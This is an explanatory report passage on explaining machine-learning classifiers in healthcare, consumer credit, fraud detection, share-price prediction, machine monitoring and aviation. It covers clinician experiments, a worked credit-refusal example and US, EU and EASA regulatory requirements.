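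The chest x-ray experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023 best shows what happens when a model is wrong. Some clinicians saw predictions from a model with a built-in bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, and these predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The accompanying heatmaps highlighted parts of the x-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Yet accuracy was only 2.3 points higher with the heatmaps, a difference that could easily be chance.

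This seriously weakens the idea that doctors will use explanations to catch a model's mistakes, though better explanations might still help. A doctor would probably have objected to an explanation that read "age 80 or over, therefore pneumonia", but a heatmap left her to work out the rule herself. The radiologists in the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite overruled the machine more often when it was wrong. Still, before relying on explanations as a safeguard, a hospital should show its own doctors some wrong predictions and count how many they catch.

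Evidence on signals is much thinner. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) has the right design. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients with no AI, with a recommended dose, and with a dose plus an explanation. The researchers measured how far each choice was from an expert panel's. But with so few clinicians, only a large effect would show up clearly, and the study reports that at least one improvement in accuracy was slight and not significant. The clinicians were also choosing doses rather than classifying recordings.

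*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) reviewed earlier comparisons of explanation types with general users. Only four used real models and real explanation methods, and only two of those used data measured at more than one time point. So nobody can yet say with much confidence how many more correct diagnoses an explanation brings for an ECG or EEG classifier. The 24-point improvement in Barnett and colleagues' experiment is much larger than any gain from explanations in the imaging studies, so most of it probably came from the predictions rather than the explanations.

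### What medical-device regulators ask for

Regulators do not generally require a model to be readable before they approve it. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 2021 were black boxes.

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, suppliers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Because suppliers need to communicate the logic only when it is available, the supplier of a deep ECG network can follow the principles without explaining each label, but it should still tell hospitals how the network performed, on which patients, and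 where it is known to fail. The principles are guidance, whereas the EU AI Act imposes legal duties.

The three agencies' earlier principles, from 2021, emphasize how well the clinician and the device perform together, which the device's accuracy alone can't show. An experiment like Barnett and colleagues' is therefore closer to what regulators want than another comparison of AUROCs. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on what suppliers should submit, including performance in different groups of patients and plans for monitoring a device in use.

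Explanations do matter for one question in American law, which is whether a program counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors, provided they can independently review the basis of each recommendation. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs and EEGs. A program that finds the discharges in an EEG would therefore not qualify, however well it explained them, though one that adds up the 2HELPS2B points after a neurologist has read the EEG might.

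## Finance and safety-critical machines: what explanations are required

A doctor who doubts a network's label can look at the ECG herself. A refused borrower usually can't check the decision in a similar way, because the bank keeps the model private. She needs the true reasons for the refusal so that she can dispute a mistake or do better next time. A fraud analyst at the same bank needs to know which of a customer's transactions to check first. The bank's model reviewers care less about any one customer than about finding the model's weaknesses before the bank loses money. A factory engineer has to decide whether to stop a machine.

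None of the main American or European rules requires a readable model for any of these people, but some of the rules are hard to satisfy without one.

### Reasons for a refused borrower

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to know why. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires specific reasons, so "you didn't reach the qualifying score" is not enough. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

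This in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement, because a lender that gives a sensible-sounding reason its model didn't use has broken the rule. But the reasons can be very brief. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also can't just pass on the key factors behind a credit bureau's score, because it has to explain its own decision.

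Lenders can choose their own method of selecting reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, both based on the points an applicant scored on each factor. One identifies the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar.

A simple scorecard provides these points directly. A deep network doesn't, so a lender that uses one has to estimate them with an attribution method. Regulation B therefore seems to allow post-hoc explanations, but the lender takes the risk that they are wrong.

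In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender can't excuse itself by claiming that its technology is too opaque to understand, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on the sample refusal forms. The withdrawals probably changed less than they seem to, because the regulation and its official comments still require accurate reasons and make no exception for complicated models.

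### One refusal and three baselines

Suppose a lender scores applicants on how many days late they paid each of their last 12 monthly bills. Everyone starts with 200 points, then loses one point per day late in months 1 to 6 and two points per day late in months 7 to 12, the most recent. The pass mark is 100. One applicant's record, from the oldest month to the latest, is

0, 10, 20, 20, 8, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 0.

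She loses 58 points for the older half and 50 for the recent half, which leaves her with 92, and the lender refuses her.

The model is a weighted sum, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions. For each month, she loses points equal to that month's weight times the difference between her lateness and the baseline's. Suppose applicants who narrowly passed averaged ten days late in each older month and three in each recent month, for an average score of 104, while all applicants averaged two days late in every month, for a score of 164.

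| Baseline | Points lost, months 1–6 | Points lost, months 7–12 | Reasons, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on time | 58 | 50 | Older late payments; recent late payments |
| Average of all applicants | 46 | 26 | Older late payments; recent late payments |
| Average of those who just passed | −2 | 14 | Recent late payments |

All three rows are correct. The applicant's older payments were slightly better than those of people who just passed, so they can't explain why those people passed and she didn't. Compared with all applicants, though, her older payments were the bigger problem. The last two baselines correspond to the two methods the CFPB describes, so two lenders with identical models could give her different reasons and each cite the official comments in support.

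The grouping of months also matters. If the lender lists single months, the four that count most against her are 3, 4, 10 and 11 with every baseline. The older half drops out of the last row only because her punctual payments in months 1 and 6 offset the late ones in between. Critics of post-hoc explanation in adversarial settings worried about this kind of freedom, and the lender has it here even though the model is completely readable.

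The applicant can't tell from any of these reasons what to do next. If she pays the next two bills on time, the ten-day delay in month 2 drops out of her record, and her score rises to 102. A lender with a readable model could easily work this out for her, but Regulation B doesn't require it.

If the lender used a deep network on the same payments, the reasons would also depend on the attribution method and perhaps on the software. The lender should at least test each reason by changing the payments it refers to and rerunning the network. In the simple model, paying on time in month 10 alone would have raised the applicant's score to 112. If such a change hardly affected the network's output, "recent late payments" would be a doubtful reason to put in a letter.

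### Which transactions to check for fraud

A thief who takes over a bank account often leaves a trail, such as a login from a new device, then a changed password and a large transfer. *TimeSHAP* (2020) tested its version of SHAP for sequences on a real detector of such takeovers. The detector was a recurrent network, which reads events in order and keeps a running summary of them. The data consisted of about 20 million transactions, logins and changes to account settings, each with location and demographic data.

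On the test data, the detector caught 79.9% of fraud and raised false alarms on 0.89% of legitimate cases. But fraud is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 cases were fraudulent, the detector would catch about 80 and raise about 890 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. An analyst has to review every alarm, and an explanation that points to the changed password could save her from reading the customer's whole history.

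Generating the explanations takes a lot of computing. *TimeSHAP* explained every sequence that the detector flagged, using up to 32,000 altered combinations of events for each. It found this number to be the best compromise between computation and reliability. Explaining the 970 alarms in the example could take about 31 million runs of the network. Integrated Gradients would need far fewer, provided the bank has access to the network's gradients.

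An unfaithful explanation does less harm when reviewing suspected fraud than in a refusal letter, because the analyst can phone the customer and ask about the transfer. If the heatmap highlights the wrong event, she mostly loses time. But if that event looks harmless, she may dismiss a real theft. The detector's recall and false-alarm rate don't measure how often this happens, but a bank could find out by testing its analysts on past cases with and without the explanations.

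### Sixty days of share prices

In some financial problems, there may be almost nothing to explain. In SharePriceIncrease, the earnings-report dataset that Middlehurst and colleagues added to the UCR problems, a classifier has to predict a jump in a company's share price from only 60 days of prices. Traders can see the same prices, and if an obvious pattern came before a jump, they would buy early and the pattern would tend to disappear.

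Suppose 70% of the shares don't jump, and a network is right 70% of the time on new shares. The network is then no more accurate than a program that always predicts "no jump". Integrated Gradients will still give each of the 60 days a score, and the scores will add up as the method requires. If the network memorised a random fluctuation in the third week of some training series, a heatmap that highlights that week is faithful to the network, but an investor can't learn anything about the market from it.

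A readable model has the same problem. A series of 60 points contains 1,711 subsequences of three points or more, so a thousand training series provide about 1.7 million possible shapelets. Some will separate the training classes well by chance. A shapelet tree would show one of these clearly on the chart, and an analyst could probably think of an explanation for it.

Before examining an explanation, users should check that the classifier does better on later data than always predicting the most common label. A second check is to train another network on shuffled labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did with images. If it does equally well on new shares, the original network probably hasn't learned anything worth explaining.

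### The bank's own reviewers

Large American banks employ people to challenge their models before and during use. The main guidance for this work was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it, along with a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

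The new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor control of its models leads it to break the law or operate unsafely.

The guidance recommends that reviewers check whether a model's design makes sense, but it doesn't require the model to be readable. If examining a model's underlying theory is impractical, reviewers can use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They should also compare the model's predictions with what later happened, which is the outcome testing that Ghassemi and colleagues want in medicine.

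Benchmarking could serve much the same purpose as the reporting rule that Rudin proposed. A reviewer could train a scorecard on the same payment histories and see how much accuracy the deep network adds. But the guidance leaves this to the bank, and the comparison model doesn't have to be readable. The Federal Reserve does treat complexity as increasing a model's risk, so a bank may have to do more work to justify a network than a scorecard.

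Reviewers can sometimes test a credit model much more thoroughly than a hospital can test an ECG network. If the model sorts each monthly payment into one of four levels of lateness, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible twelve-month histories. At 10,000 runs a second, a reviewer could test them all in 28 minutes and establish whether paying later ever improves an applicant's score. That would be a fault, and a heatmap of a single applicant might never reveal it. The test holds any other inputs, such as income, fixed, so the reviewer would have to repeat it for a range of values.

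The guidance acknowledges that a bank may never receive the code or training data for an outside supplier's model. The bank should still try to understand the model's design and monitor its results. This is reasonable because the bank can run altered histories through the model without the code, as long as it has permission to use the model many times.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that covers both consumer lending and machine safety. It sets its heaviest duties for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is systems for uses listed in Annex III, including assessing consumers' creditworthiness. The second is mainly safety components in products that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

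Three articles deal with explanation. Under Article 13, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, which includes being able to interpret the output, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop the system.

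Under Article 86, someone seriously harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements.

None of the three articles requires a readable model. A bank could try to comply with a post-hoc explanation, but it is still unknown how strict the authorities will be about its faithfulness, because most of these duties have been postponed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the timetable and some of the categories. According to the National Law Review, the rules for credit assessment had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

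| Classifier | Source of its rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit model | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| ECG classifier in a medical device that needs outside assessment | AI Act, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine | Machinery law, to which the European Commission must add matching requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of an aircraft | Aviation law, whose new rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |

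The amendment doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the article's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit models as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a refused borrower probably can't rely on it before then.

Even after that date, many credit models may be exempt, because the duties apply to a private bank's existing model only if its design changes significantly after the rules take effect. If retraining the same network on another year of payments does not count as such a change, the borrower might get no explanation.

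The act's credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a customer whose account the bank has locked by mistake has no right to an explanation under that category. In the United States, Regulation B doesn't help with an ordinary deposit account either, because it covers only credit. Banks have a good reason not to publish how they detect fraud, but a customer who can't pay the rent because of a locked account may need an explanation as urgently as a refused borrower does.

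The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude classifiers used only for quality control unrelated to safety. A classifier whose failure would endanger people still qualifies. For the crimping press, the exemption may depend on where the joints are used. It should apply if a bad joint would only cause noise in a car radio. If the joint could end up in brake wiring, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the classifier is unrelated to safety.

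### Whether to stop a machine

An engineer responding to an alarm needs a good estimate of the risk before she needs an explanation. Suppose stopping a turbine for an inspection costs $20,000 and a failure costs $1 million. Leaving injuries aside, she should stop the turbine whenever the probability of failure is above 2%. If the monitor gives a well-tested estimate of 6%, she should stop it even if nobody can explain the figure. Where a failure could injure someone, the threshold should be much lower.

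An explanation is useful when it gives an operator something to check that could change the risk estimate. If a heatmap shows that the alarm depends on one temperature sensor, she can compare it with the sensor beside it. If that sensor reads normal, the first may be faulty, and the real risk may be below 2%. With a model built on concepts such as overheating and thermal stress, she could also correct the reading and see the new prediction immediately.

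If the monitor reports no fault, a reassuring heatmap can't confirm that the turbine is safe. To find out how often the monitor misses faults, the company has to keep inspecting some of the machines that the monitor reports as healthy.

### Aircraft crews and maintenance engineers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed guidance on explanations. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, separates the explanations that developers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those for users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

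The guidance explicitly includes post-hoc methods. For explaining single outputs, it lists saliency maps and local approximations, the family that includes LIME. But these are examples from image recognition and are expected to change with further research. Engine vibration records may require other methods, for the same reasons that ECGs do.

How much the user needs to know depends on how much the system does:

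| Level | What the system does | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what a person can already see | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A and 2B | Works alongside a person | Enough to cooperate, or to argue about a plan |
| 3A | Acts alone unless a person overrides it | Enough to judge when to override it |
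| 3B | Acts with no user at all | None |

A program that advises a maintenance engineer whether to ground an aircraft would probably belong to EASA's level 1B. EASA wants the program's explanations to be clear, to suit the engineer's expertise and the time available, and to let her judge whether the advice is appropriate. In an emergency, it may be better to give the crew an explanation afterwards, because reading it could distract them from flying.

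The explanation must also be valid, and the guidance is weakest here. EASA suggests ways for a manufacturer to meet the requirements for clarity, relevance and timing, but Issue 02 has only one sentence on validity and suggests no method. A manufacturer could show engineers a clear heatmap at the right moment and still have little idea whether it reflects how the network reached its output. The deletion tests that Turbé and colleagues ran on ECGs would be a sensible starting point for checking this.

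Much of the guidance would be useful even without explanations. EASA treats evidence that a system works as intended as a precondition for explaining it. It also wants systems to report the confidence of their outputs and detect inputs outside the range for which their performance is guaranteed. If an engine runs hotter than any in the training data, a warning is probably more useful to the engineer than a heatmap explaining an unreliable prediction. Airborne systems should also record their inputs and outputs in memory that can survive a crash, so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

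Issue 02 is guidance, and the binding rules are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act. In June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August, which would extend the guidance to more autonomous systems. Both were still proposals in September, when EASA (2026) presented *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* to a conference of aviation authorities.

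In that paper, EASA wants the level of explanation to fit the safety and operational context, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This could spare a maintenance company a lot of work, but full verification would have to include the tool's healthy results as well as its alarms. Engineers who inspect only the flagged engines leave unverified the ones that will fly because the tool passed them as healthy.
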